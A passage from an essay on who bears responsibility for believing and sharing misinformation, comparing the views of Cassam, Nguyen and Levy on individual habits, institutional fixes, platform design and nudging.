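The case for blame is stronger when people share things. In the study by Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, far more Republicans would have considered sharing the headline about migrants with suicide vests than rated it as accurate, so many of those willing to share it must have been able to see that it was doubtful. People who don't have time to evaluate everything can be excused for being wrong about some things, but they don't have to forward a story they're unsure about, and leaving it alone takes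 no time.

Nguyen accepts that people can still bear some responsibility. He thinks they should revise their rules when they see signs of error, but adds that others can hide those signs, for example by teaching people in advance to distrust every critic. A fairer test than Cassam's may therefore be whether Oliver has ignored evidence that he had reason to trust, not just whether such evidence existed.

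### Who should act

The views differ on who bears the main responsibility. If Cassam is right, readers need better habits, and schools should help them develop these. Nguyen also advises readers to be suspicious of any idea that is too pleasing, just as he has learned to ask what is in food that tastes too good. He doesn't expect this or any other rule to work permanently, because manipulators will adapt.

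Levy thinks that lessons in critical thinking have small and short-lived benefits, and that the institutions that vouch for sources should act. He compares this kind of pollution to ordinary pollution. If one university stops exaggerating its research, it alone is put at a disadvantage and little changes, so everyone has to act together, and some will need to be forced. His most specific proposal is that scientists agree on a list of journals that publish almost anything for a fee, and that universities refuse to pay those fees or give researchers credit for publishing in them.

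The arguments about flooding suggest that responsibility lies with the platforms, which fill feeds by design and choose what goes into them. Individuals can leave, but they may lose touch with friends or need the platform for work. Critical ignoring involves less sacrifice, but each person still has to deal with the flood alone. Government regulation could go further, but it raises worries about free speech.

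In the invented example, it's easier to fix the environment than the reader. If a platform removes 23 of the 45 forged posts, 80 of the remaining 122 posts with the logo are true, or just under 66%. The logo is then slightly better than the reader's own check again, for everyone who sees it. The lessons on lateral reading in Wineburg's school trial took five hours per student. But a student who has learned to check a source can use the skill on any site, while removing forgeries helps only where somebody finds them.

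Changing the environment also looks manipulative to some people. Levy wants to make it harder for people without expertise to look like experts, and he accepts that this is close to nudging, or influencing choices by changing how people encounter the options. Critics object that nudges bypass reasoning. For example, candidates listed first on a ballot paper gain a small advantage, although the order is usually random and gives nobody a reason to vote for them.

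Levy answers that a cue can be evidence, so somebody who arranges cues honestly is giving people reasons. This holds for a platform that ranks accurate outlets higher, provided readers know that it does. Otherwise a high ranking is no better as evidence than a candidate's place on the ballot. Levy concedes that people will be sceptical of repairs made by institutions they distrust, and he expects any gain in trust to take a long time. Oliver would have no more reason to believe a platform's label than the studies he has already dismissed.
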